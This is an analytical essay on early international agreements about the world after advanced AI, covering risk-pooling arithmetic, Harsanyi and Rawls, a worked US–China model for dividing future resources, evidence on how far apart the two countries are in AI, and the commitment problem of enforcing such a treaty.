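# Early international agreements before transformative AI: types, feasibility and expected value

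## What early agreements are and why timing matters

A householder and an insurer can both gain from a contract as long as nobody knows whether lightning will strike the house. The householder pays a small premium and no longer faces ruin. The insurer, which insures thousands of such houses, collects slightly more than it expects to pay out. Once lightning has struck, the householder would gladly pay ten times the premium, but no insurer would accept it.

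Agreements about the world after advanced AI may work in the same way. Governments, companies and private people do not yet know who will control the most capable systems, how much wealth those systems will create, or which moral views will hold up once people have better tools for thinking. An early agreement is a commitment that parties make about such outcomes while the outcomes are still uncertain. Fin Moorhouse makes the case for these agreements, using the lightning example, in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that some deals depend on the uncertainty itself, so people will make them only while it lasts.

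Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It might arrive through an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress in which AI systems do the AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that such a period would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They reason that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI cognitive labour matches human cognitive labour, the combined total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. But new treaties can take years to negotiate, even with very good AI advice.

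Under those conditions a modest lead might turn into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others. Rivals can bargain only until then, because afterwards the loser has nothing to offer that the winner could not simply take. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has built superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), it no longer has an incentive to share. They expect something similar within countries. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but as it becomes clearer who stands to gain such power, those people will work to keep it.

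The preference for a sure 20% comes from risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. A risk-neutral actor would be indifferent between the two offers. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a party values as much as the gamble. For a risk-averse party, it is lower than the gamble's average, and the difference is the most the party would give up, on average, to avoid the risk.

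An early agreement that works is also a form of lock-in, a decision that becomes very hard to reverse and shapes the long-term future. The usual advice is to put off lock-in until people know more, and the main objection to early agreements is the fear that people would bind themselves before they are wise enough. Moorhouse accepts much of this objection but replies that waiting also has a downside, because some of the gains from an agreement disappear as people learn more.

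### Three things nobody knows yet

The United States and China could agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise end up with the larger share. They would install automated systems to monitor and enforce the terms.

It may instead concern how large the total will be. In Moorhouse's example, Beth pays Bill if private owners have received rights to resources in space by 2060, and Bill pays Beth if they have not. Extra resources keep their value better for Bill, so he ends up with more on average, while Beth gets a safer future.

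An early agreement can also be a bet on which moral views inquiry will vindicate. Adam pays Annie if AI systems conclude, after extensive reflection, that moral realism (roughly, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion) is correct, and Annie pays Adam if they conclude that it is not. Annie accepts because she most wants resources for doing good if moral facts exist.

Unlike an ordinary bet, these deals don't require the parties to disagree about the odds. Two people who back different horses both expect to profit, but they can't both have the odds right, and one of them might well withdraw if they compared their evidence. Beth and Bill could compare everything they know, agree on the probability for 2060, and still want to sign, because they differ in how much extra wealth matters to them in a rich world and in a poor one. Adam and Annie can likewise agree on how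 likely moral realism is. In the American–Chinese case, the two sides don't need to differ at all, as long as both dislike the gamble.

### Why two cautious parties gain by pooling

Two parties who want the same thing and agree about everything can still both gain from a swap. Moorhouse works through a small example in an appendix. A and B face two equally likely states of the world. In one, A has 100 units of resources and B has 25; in the other, the amounts are reversed. Each values resources by their square root, so four times the resources are worth only twice as much.

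| | State 1 (probability ½) | State 2 (probability ½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no deal | 100 | 25 | 7.5 |
| B, no deal | 25 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Each, with an equal split | 62.5 | 62.5 | 7.91 |

Without a deal, each party's expected utility is half of √100 plus half of √25, or 7.5. If they agree in advance to split the 125 units equally whatever happens, each gets 62.5 units, which gives a utility of √62.5, or about 7.91.

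The gain comes from moving units to where they add more utility, while the total number of units stays the same. When A is rich, it hands over 37.5 units and loses about 2.1 in utility, and when A is poor, it receives 37.5 units and gains about 2.9. The two cases are equally likely, so the swap raises A's expected utility, and B's for the same reason. The original gamble had a certainty equivalent of 56.25 units (7.5 squared) for each party, and the deal gives each of them 62.5. Giving each party 56.25 units would leave a surplus of 12.5 units, which the parties can bargain over.

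This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, the utility of the average outcome is higher than the average utility of the outcomes. Moorhouse's only condition is that the risks to A and B are imperfectly correlated, so that at least sometimes one is doing well while the other is doing badly.

Real negotiations are messier than this example. A and B have identical prospects, so an equal split is the obvious one, but a party with better odds would hold out for more than half. The total is also the same in both states. If the total might shrink, pooling cannot remove that risk, and two equally cautious parties cannot relieve each other of it. They need someone who minds the risk less, as Bill does. The argument also depends on the parties being risk-averse. That is a reasonable assumption about most people but a more debatable one about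 governments, since a leadership that wanted supremacy above all else would rather gamble.

Information can destroy a bargain of this sort. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that news arriving before people have traded settles the risk before anyone can share it. If a list of who was going to fall ill were published the day before a health insurer opened, it would ruin the market for the people who needed insurance. Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, show that free and accurate public information can leave a society worse off under some conditions, because it weakens insurance through the market. But it also lets people who see a shock coming prepare for it on their own.

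*On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing* (Denderski and Stoltenberg 2015) comes closer to the case of rival states. It models countries that insure one another against bad years through contracts with limited enforceability, where each country also has private signals about its own future income. Better public information reduces the scope for sharing risk, as Hirshleifer said, but it also eases adverse selection, where those keenest to insure may be the ones who secretly know they are bad risks. For an agreement about AI, this suggests that both sides must share the same uncertainty about who will win. If Washington had secret evidence that American laboratories had nearly won, it would refuse an even split, and if it seemed eager to sign, Beijing would have to wonder whether it secretly expected to lose. Moorhouse avoids this problem by assuming that both powers agree on the odds.

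### Choosing from behind a veil

The idea that people choose better arrangements when they do not know their own place in them predates the debate about AI. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace it to two papers by the economist John Harsanyi. The first, from 1953, briefly sketches what became known as the Impartial Observer Theorem. An observer must choose between societies, with an equal chance of becoming any member of the one chosen. If the observer follows the standard rules for rational choice under risk, the best society is the one with the highest expected utility, which equals its members' average utility because the chances are equal. The second paper, from 1955, reviews that result and adds the Social Aggregation Theorem, which does not need the observer. If every individual and society as a whole rank risky prospects by the same standard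 rules, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then society's ranking must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The philosopher John Rawls named the thought experiment the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His parties choose principles for their society without knowing their class or natural talents. Rawls thought they would apply maximin, which means picking the arrangement whose worst position is least bad, rather than calculate averages. For A and B above, both rules favour the equal split. If they were instead offered a sure 30 units each, the rules would give different answers. A maximin chooser would accept, since 30 is more than 25, while Harsanyi's chooser would refuse, since √30 is only about 5.5. Early agreements of the kind Moorhouse describes need only a chooser like Harsanyi's who is sufficiently risk-averse.

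Nick Bostrom applied this idea to AI. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 28*, his book *Superintelligence* (2014) recommended starting international collaboration early, so that the parties benefit from not knowing which of them will gain most from it. He also recognised that few people see the project as important at such an early stage. Hardly any government therefore cares enough to negotiate when uncertainty about who will gain most is greatest.

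In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue that it would be "generally advantageous" to adopt an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains from superintelligence. They reason that nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, and that most actors benefit less from each additional unit of wealth. They extend this reasoning to power, because most people would much rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Their policy aims include enough institutional stability for actors to trade "behind the current veil of ignorance".

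That is an argument for insurance, and the word "current" suggests that the veil will lift. But Bostrom and colleagues do not argue that the chance will lapse, or that states should sign something before it does. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) is more explicit about timing. It proposes that AI firms pledge a significant part of any extremely large future profits to the common good, and that the pledge be in force before any single firm has a serious prospect of such profits. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) and Moorhouse (2026) make the full claim, that the opportunity for agreement will end and the gains from it will be lost.

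Moorhouse also suggests that the more evenly ignorance is spread, the more the resulting agreements should resemble those that serve everyone's welfare. After the veil lifts, bargaining power decides the terms. He calls the analogy imperfect for two reasons. First, real parties are behind only a partial veil. China, for example, knows that it is China and roughly how many chips it has. Bargaining power therefore shapes the terms from the start, and it does so more the further the odds are from even. Second, philosophers dispute what Harsanyi proved. Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that he never connected the utilities in his theorems, which represent choices under risk, with how well people's lives go. *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves 2016) defends him against them. The simpler case for early agreements doesn't depend on this dispute, because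 it requires only that each party does better by its own standards.

The analogy also fails because Harsanyi's observer might turn out to be anybody, whereas the signatories of a treaty between two great powers know they will not become citizens of a third country. Their ignorance therefore gives them no reason to provide for that country. Bostrom and colleagues do argue for a universal share, using the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but still bears its risk. However, they derive her claim from fairness about risk, not from the veil. The thought experiment also doesn't have to account for broken agreements. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the short version of Moorhouse's essay, objected that history is full of powerful parties that dishonoured their deals.

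### Agreements that need no veil

Some agreements would make sense even if everyone knew who was ahead. Two countries that both fear losing control of their AI systems can each gain from a mutual slowdown, whichever of them has the lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on ignorance about who is ahead. If cooperation makes the total enormous, a smaller share of it can be worth more than a rival could expect from winning the contest. For example, 40 per cent of a future ten times as rich is four times as much as all of the poorer one. In practice, the two kinds of agreement may be combined. *Law-Following AI 3*, a post about the credibility of promises made before advanced AI, gives an example in which two leading nations agree not to race and to split the economic gains.

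These agreements compete with the uncertainty-dependent ones for the same diplomats and summits, and for much of the same inspection machinery. A treaty that divides future resources therefore has to be worth more than whatever those people could have achieved with a slowdown. Negotiators can't simply leave the slowdown until they have dealt with the bargains that expire, because a slowdown has a deadline too. There is no point in agreeing one after the dangerous systems exist.

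## A fixed division of future resources between the United States and China

A treaty that divides future resources is worth most to states that would otherwise gamble everything on winning. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse describes this gamble with a simple model in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. With a deal, they divide the 10,000 units in agreed proportions. Both governments know these outcomes and agree on the probability, p, that the United States would win.

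Moorhouse also assumes that states care about orders of magnitude, so he measures the value of resources by their base-10 logarithm. A state with 1 unit scores 0, a state with 100 units scores 2, and a state with 10,000 units scores 4. Going from 1 unit to 100 is therefore worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000.

### The least each side would accept

If the United States refuses a deal, it scores 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 4p. The number whose logarithm is 4p is 10^(4p), so that is its certainty equivalent. China wins with probability 1 − p, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1−p)). These are the minimums that the two sides would accept, and subtracting them from the 10,000 units gives the surplus:

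Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Chance that the US wins (p) | US minimum | China's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, each side would settle for 100 units, and an equal split would give it fifty times that. Both governments would prefer any American share between 1% and 99% to racing, which leaves them a wide range to bargain over. At p = 0.99, the United States would insist on at least 91% of the total, and China would accept about 0.01%.

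Both governments would prefer an even split to racing if the American chance of winning, p, were between about 0.075 and 0.925. Half the resources, or 5,000 units, has a score of about 3.70. The United States prefers that to racing if 4p is below 3.70, which means p must be below about 0.925. The same calculation for China requires 1 − p to be below about 0.925, so p must be above about 0.075. Outside this range the two could still find a deal, but the favourite would want more than half.

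### Why the surplus shrinks, and who gains by waiting

A government that is behind might prefer to wait in the hope that its odds improve. Moorhouse proves in an appendix that waiting reduces the surplus on average, whatever the current odds are.

The American chance, p, is a martingale, meaning that its expected value tomorrow equals its value today. If both governments expected p to rise from 0.8 now to 0.85 next year, they would already have reason to put it at 0.85. News will move p, but nobody can predict whether it will rise or fall on average.

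The other is that the surplus is concave in p. It peaks at p = 0.5 and falls faster further from the peak. (Its second derivative, −16 ln²(10) × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1−p))), is always negative.) A move away from the peak therefore reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards it would increase it. By Jensen's inequality, which also explained the gain from pooling, the expected surplus tomorrow can be no larger than the surplus today.

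Suppose p is 0.8 today, and next year's news will move it to 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. The surplus is now 8,409 units. It would rise to 9,353 if the race tightened (p = 0.7) and fall to 6,016 if the American lead grew (p = 0.9), for an average of 7,685. Waiting a year therefore reduces the expected surplus by 724 units.

The two sides do not share that loss equally. The table shows what each would receive if they always split the surplus equally on top of their minimums. It also shows the guaranteed amount that each would value as much as waiting for next year's deal.

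| | Deal today (p = 0.8) | Next year, if p = 0.7 | Next year, if p = 0.9 | Sure amount worth as much as waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,789 | 5,308 | 6,989 | 6,091 |
| China | 4,211 | 4,692 | 3,011 | 3,759 |

The United States, as the favourite, would on average be able to demand more next year, because good news would raise the minimum it would accept from 1,585 units to 3,981, while bad news would lower it only to 631. China therefore loses by waiting, even though the odds might shift in its favour. Moorhouse points out that the weaker side can offer the stronger one a larger share to sign now. If China gave up a further 400 units today, the United States would have 6,189 and China 3,811, and both would be better off than if they waited. This applies the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely and at no cost will find the arrangement with the largest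 joint gain.

But the fund for such a payment is smaller than the fall in the surplus suggests. A deal reached next year would still divide 10,000 units, and waiting only makes its terms riskier. The last column of the table adds up to about 9,850, so the delay loses about 150 units, not 724. But if next year's news settles the race, nobody will sign afterward, and waiting will be worth no more than the race itself, which is 1,585 units to the United States and about 6 to China. The urgency of an early deal therefore depends on how abruptly one side could win. If the odds drift by a few points a year, a decade of negotiation loses little. An intelligence explosion could move them from 0.8 to certainty too quickly for the two sides to negotiate.

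### Changing the assumptions

The surplus comes entirely from risk aversion. If states valued resources in proportion to their amount, the American certainty equivalent would be the average, 10,000p + (1 − p), and the Chinese one would be 10,000(1 − p) + p. These add up to 10,001, the total the two powers would hold after a race, so the surplus would be zero at any odds. The square-root utility from the earlier example with A and B lies between these cases and gives a surplus of about 4,900 units at p = 0.5 and 1,763 at p = 0.9.

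Moorhouse's assumption of logarithmic utility is a strong one. It implies that a government would take a guaranteed 1% of the future over a coin toss for all of it, and there is no direct evidence of how any government ranks gambles of this size. The argument can rely on a weaker assumption, because an even split at even odds only requires a government to prefer a guaranteed half to a coin toss for everything.

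Governments may also disagree about the odds. Suppose each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.90, which cannot be right for both. Each then demands 3,981 units, for a total of 7,962, so a deal is still possible with 2,038 units left over. A deal becomes impossible when each side demands more than half, which happens at about 0.925, the same number as before. At 0.95, each would demand 6,310 units, and no division could satisfy both. If the parties are less cautious, less overconfidence is enough to prevent a deal. With square-root utility, the limit falls to about 0.70.

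It matters even more whether states care about amount or about rank. Imagine two governments that each want only to be ahead of the other. Each scores 1 for finishing ahead, 0 for finishing behind and one half for a tie. The scores always add up to 1, with or without a deal, so any agreement that one side prefers to racing is worse for the other. At even odds, both would be indifferent between a tie and racing, and at any other odds the favourite would refuse a tie. Agreement becomes somewhat easier if being behind hurts more than being ahead pleases. If a tie is worth 0.7 to each side, both would accept one as long as p is between 0.3 and 0.7. Such states might agree to equal shares, but they could not agree to the lopsided deals that the logarithmic model allows at p = 0.95.

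The race may also end badly for both countries. Miles Brundage argues that competitive pressure leads companies and states to cut corners on safety, which threatens accidents, misuse or war. His paper is one of five in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks.) In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so the mere fear that a rival is about to win could provoke a preventive attack.

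A deal becomes more attractive in Moorhouse's model if the race has a 20% chance of leaving both powers with 1 unit and the deal removes this danger. At p = 0.95, the American minimum falls from 6,310 units to 1,096, and the surplus rises from 3,688 to about 8,900. Two governments that each rate their own chance at 0.95 can now agree, since each demands only 1,096 units. Even risk-neutral states gain, because the deal raises their expected combined total by about 2,000 units. Governments that care only about rank would accept a tie for p between 0.375 and 0.625 if they consider mutual ruin as bad as losing.

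But dividing resources doesn't by itself make AI development safe. If both countries kept building at the same speed after signing, disaster would be as likely as without the deal, and the limits on an even split would again be 0.08 and 0.92. The extra gain comes from slowing down, or from whatever precautions the countries take once they no longer fear losing.

### Would the winner take everything?

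Moorhouse assumes that without a deal, somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, disputes that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A state that had AGI would still need to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and Stokes warns that this could sometimes prove unworkable. He describes five ways in which AGI might alter the balance of power: faster economic growth, control over the information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Misalignment or loss of control could weaken whichever state developed AGI first.

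James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives a military reason for doubt. He expects both powers to remain vulnerable to nuclear weapons. A disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence would be enormously complex, nobody could test it under real conditions, and the other side could respond with decoys, randomised deployments and other ways of delivering warheads. Even a state with a massive lead in economic and conventional military power could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

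These objections change the numbers less than one might expect. Suppose that nuclear weapons let the loser keep its present 10 units, while the winner still takes the new resources. At even odds, each side's minimum rises from 100 units to 316, and the surplus is still about 9,370. Deterrence protects a homeland, but it is much less clear that it would protect a claim to energy or materials elsewhere in the solar system. If the loser could also secure a tenth of the total, leaving the winner with 9,000 units and the loser with 1,000, the surplus would be 4,000.

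Or suppose there is a 90% chance that neither power will dominate and each will end up with 5,000 units without a treaty. In the remaining 10% of cases, each side is equally likely to get 10,000 units or 1. Each side would then want about 3,380 units to forgo the gamble, leaving a surplus of about 3,240. Under logarithmic utility, each side would give up a large amount to avoid a small risk of losing nearly everything. But if governments' advisers thought dominance unlikely, the treaty would probably never become a priority.

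Much depends on whether a small lead grows or fades. RAND has modelled two economies competing over AGI in which better technology leads to wider deployment, the leader learns from deployment how to improve the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. An early advantage can compound through this feedback loop. An OpenAI paper on AI and international security also highlights diffusion, because a lead erodes faster when capabilities spread faster.

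Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. Moorhouse's bargain belongs to the first phase and perhaps the second. But CNAS notes that the phases might blur if the arrival of AGI is neither discrete nor observable. The state likely to win could become certain to win without the other noticing, and might then negotiate in bad faith. In her paper in the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of not knowing what a rival can do also invites miscalculation, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. This conflicts with the case for early agreements, because she sees the uncertainty that makes a bargain possible as the main source of instability. The two states would have to reach an agreement while they were still uncertain, but before either acted on a wrong guess.

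### How far apart the two countries are

Most measurements put the United States ahead of China in AI by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capabilities index. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, Inc. Russia reported.

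The race looks much closer in raw scores. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that the gap had fallen from 15% earlier in the year to 9% in May and then to 3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model, but only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

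These findings are compatible because, when the leading models all score close together on a test, a few percentage points can represent many months of work. Composite indices that include harder tests still show a wide gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The article also cites an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, partly because Washington has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and partly because American laboratories have tightened their defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

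The American lead in computing hardware is probably larger. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending his government's export policy, so his estimate should be discounted somewhat. The Commerce Department had tightened export restrictions four days earlier, including those on overseas data centres. Private American investment in AI, $285.9 billion according to the Stanford figures in Caixin Global, also suggests an American lead.

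This evidence makes the United States the favourite, but it doesn't show whether p is closer to 0.6 or to 0.95. At 0.6 the surplus would be enormous and an even split easy to justify, while at 0.95 Washington would want at least 63% of everything. A seven-month lead means little if both countries need another decade and China builds enough chips in the meantime, but it could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. If a century of progress takes less than ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a seven-month lead corresponds to about six years of progress at today's pace.

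The two governments may not agree on their chances either. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Suppose Washington put its own chance at 0.9 and Beijing put its own at 0.5. Their minimums would be 3,981 and 100 units, so the disagreement would reduce the surplus but still leave 5,919 units.

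The obstacle is more likely the favourite's incentive to wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to keep their AI lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the demand for a bigger lead comes more from anxiety about losing than from measured capabilities. If she is right, the United States could keep improving its bargaining position for years without feeling ready to bargain.

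So far, the two governments have agreed on much smaller things. After their summit in late September 2026, they planned further talks and a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. In November, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Dividing the resources of the long-term future would require far more trust than setting up a reporting channel, and some way to hold both sides to the agreement.

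### Should anyone else want this deal?

A bargain that suits two governments can still be bad for the world. Moorhouse nevertheless thinks an outsider with no stake in either power should usually welcome a division, for two reasons. First, a single victor might be an autocrat who imposes parochial values on everyone and leaves nobody anywhere else to go. With two systems, people could compare them, and the systems could compete. Second, someone who doesn't know which values are right should hesitate to stake the whole future on one set, especially if holders of different values could trade, each giving way on what matters less to them.

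In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) explains why the quality of the future deserves this much attention. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of what it could. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which society can steer itself towards very good outcomes, whatever they turn out to be, rather than for a particular ideal society. In viatopia, catastrophic risk would be low, many moral views could flourish, and people would reflect carefully before making major decisions.

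Dividing the future between two powers does not guarantee a viatopia, and diversity alone adds less than it seems to. Suppose each power has an independent 10% chance of governing by good values. If one of them wins everything, there is a 10% chance that the whole future goes well. If they split the future equally, there is a 19% chance that at least one half goes well, but the expected share that goes well is still 10%. The division raises that share only if the better half can influence the worse one, by trade or by example, or if each power governs better because it has a rival. These effects are plausible, but not if the powers are closed blocs that keep their citizens in and each other's ideas out. The two powers could also fight each other later.

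Critics of China's government object that the treaty would guarantee the Communist Party a permanent share of the universe and do nothing for Chinese citizens who might have hoped for a different government. Much of Washington's strategic thinking is about gaining an advantage over China rather than agreeing to a fixed division. In a CNAS report (2025), Stokes makes nine recommendations for steering the stakes of AI in America's favour, including countering authoritarian digital infrastructure and preparing to steal AGI technology if China develops it first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with Beijing, but he does not recommend dividing future resources.

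A critic who values the future in proportion to democracies' share of it would prefer the race to an even split whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.8, the race gives democracies 80% on average, while the even split gives them 50%. The same critic should object less to an 80–20 division, which yields the same average as the race without a one-in-five chance of total defeat. If Moorhouse's logarithm is even roughly right, Beijing would accept, since 2,000 units is more than 300 times its minimum at those odds. The objection therefore applies more to equal shares than to division itself, unless the critic thinks an authoritarian state should never receive a guaranteed share. It also assumes that the United States would stay democratic after total victory. A government with no rival abroad and an AI-run military at home would face few checks. MacAskill lists preventing autocracy after AGI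 among his priorities.

The remaining objection is that the treaty gives away a future that belongs to everyone. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in neither country. Moorhouse's general defence of voluntary deals requires that nobody else is hurt, and a treaty that awards all future resources to its two signatories doesn't obviously meet that condition. Supporters of the treaty can reply that other countries would be no better off under a single victor, and that two great powers might compete for their support. But a treaty could also remove the reason to compete. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that weaker states could lose access to data, computing power or models in a dispute over something as ordinary as taxation. If the division were settled, those states might have no second supplier.

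The surplus is large enough to give other countries a share. If the two powers set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 units for everyone else and kept 4,000 each, both would still prefer the deal to racing for any p between about 0.10 and 0.90. In the model, however, they have no reason to do so, because countries that cannot win the race have nothing to threaten them with. Other governments would have to secure their share while the United States and China still need something from them, such as chip-making equipment, minerals or military bases.

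## What could hold a division of power in place

A government that agrees to an even split of power today may find in five years that it could take everything. No court or police force above the United States and China can enforce such an agreement, so compliance would have to depend on the treaty's design or on what the other side could do about a breach.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal that is good for both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from a puzzle. War costs both sides something, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, even if one of them is nearly certain to win. He thought that two explanations for their failure to reach it held up. States know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reasons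 to lie about them. Or they may agree about everything, including who would win, and still fail because neither can trust the other to keep the settlement. (He also considered prizes that nobody can divide, but found this less convincing, because states can usually add a side payment.)

The usual example is a rising power that would like to promise moderation but cannot commit itself to keeping that promise once it is stronger. On Fearon's analysis, its rival may then go to war while it still has a good chance of winning. The rival fears the peace terms it would have to accept after the balance shifted, even if it does not expect an invasion. This can happen even when neither state is greedy or misinformed.

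Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of breakdown to a single condition. Two states share a stream of benefits, and either can use force to lock in an expected share, though fighting destroys part of the total. A state that is weak now but growing has to buy off its rival with promises about later years. Once it is strong, however, it will never accept less than it could win by force, and that limits what it can credibly promise today. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, meaning whatever is left after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. For very patient states facing a rising rival, the condition for war reduces to

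Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the benefits that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, a shift of more than 25 percentage points makes an attack rational. If it would destroy only a twentieth, a shift of just over five points is enough. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points.

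That last case might reassure two nuclear powers, but a country would lose far less by sabotaging a data centre than by fighting a nuclear war, and the formula implies that attacks are more tempting when the attacker has less to lose. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly from commitment problems. An agreement to divide the future therefore has to both restrain whichever country pulls ahead and convince the other that waiting is safe.

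### When a breach starts to pay

In Moorhouse's model, a government that breaks an even split takes the same gamble as one that refuses to sign. It gives up a certain 5,000 units for a chance at 10,000, and gets 1 if it fails. With logarithmic utility, breaking the treaty is therefore worthwhile once the chance of success passes about 92.5%, the same threshold as for refusing to sign. A government that valued resources in proportion to their amount would break the treaty at about 50%.

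For the treaty to be signed, neither government's odds of winning the race can be above that limit on the day. For it to last, their odds have to stay below the limit permanently. If the treaty only divides the proceeds, the race continues, and in Moorhouse's model somebody eventually wins it. One of the two governments will therefore pass 92.5% on its way to near-certain victory, so a lasting treaty has to change the race itself. Dividing the proceeds differently only moves the thresholds. With an 80–20 division, the party with the larger share gains from a breach once its odds exceed 97.6%, and the other party once its odds exceed 82.5%.

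The thresholds above apply if a party that cheats and fails is totally ruined, and they fall quickly if the punishment is milder.

| What a failed breach leaves the cheat | Breach pays above (logarithmic utility) | Breach pays above (linear utility) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 92.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 units | 70% | 44% |
| 2,500 units | 50% | 33% |
| 4,000 units | 24% | 17% |

If getting caught only returned a cheater to its 5,000 units, cheating would be worth trying at any chance of success. Enforcement can work by making success less likely or failure worse. In his essay for Forethought, Moorhouse points out that the usual penalties (lost reputation and sanctions) mean little to a state that expects to dominate everyone who might impose them.

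### Growing in step

Moorhouse first proposes that the two powers grow together. They would keep roughly the balance of power they agreed on at the start, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast or grabbed more than its share. He says this requires that each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, that no single breach can be decisive, and that both governments care enough about future cooperation.

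The patience requirement comes from the theory of repeated games. Suppose each year of cooperation is worth 3 to a government, a year of successful cheating is worth 5, and every year after cooperation collapses is worth 1. Let δ be the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating once is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when δ is ½ or more, so even a fairly impatient government would comply.

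Now suppose a breach has a chance f of being final and bringing the cheat 5 a year forever. The required δ becomes ½ divided by (1 − f). At f = 0.3 it is 0.71, which a government that thinks in decades still meets easily. At f = 0.5 it reaches 1, and no amount of patience is enough. Fearon makes the same point with two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of retaliation cannot hold them to a truce, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the victim won't be alive to retaliate.

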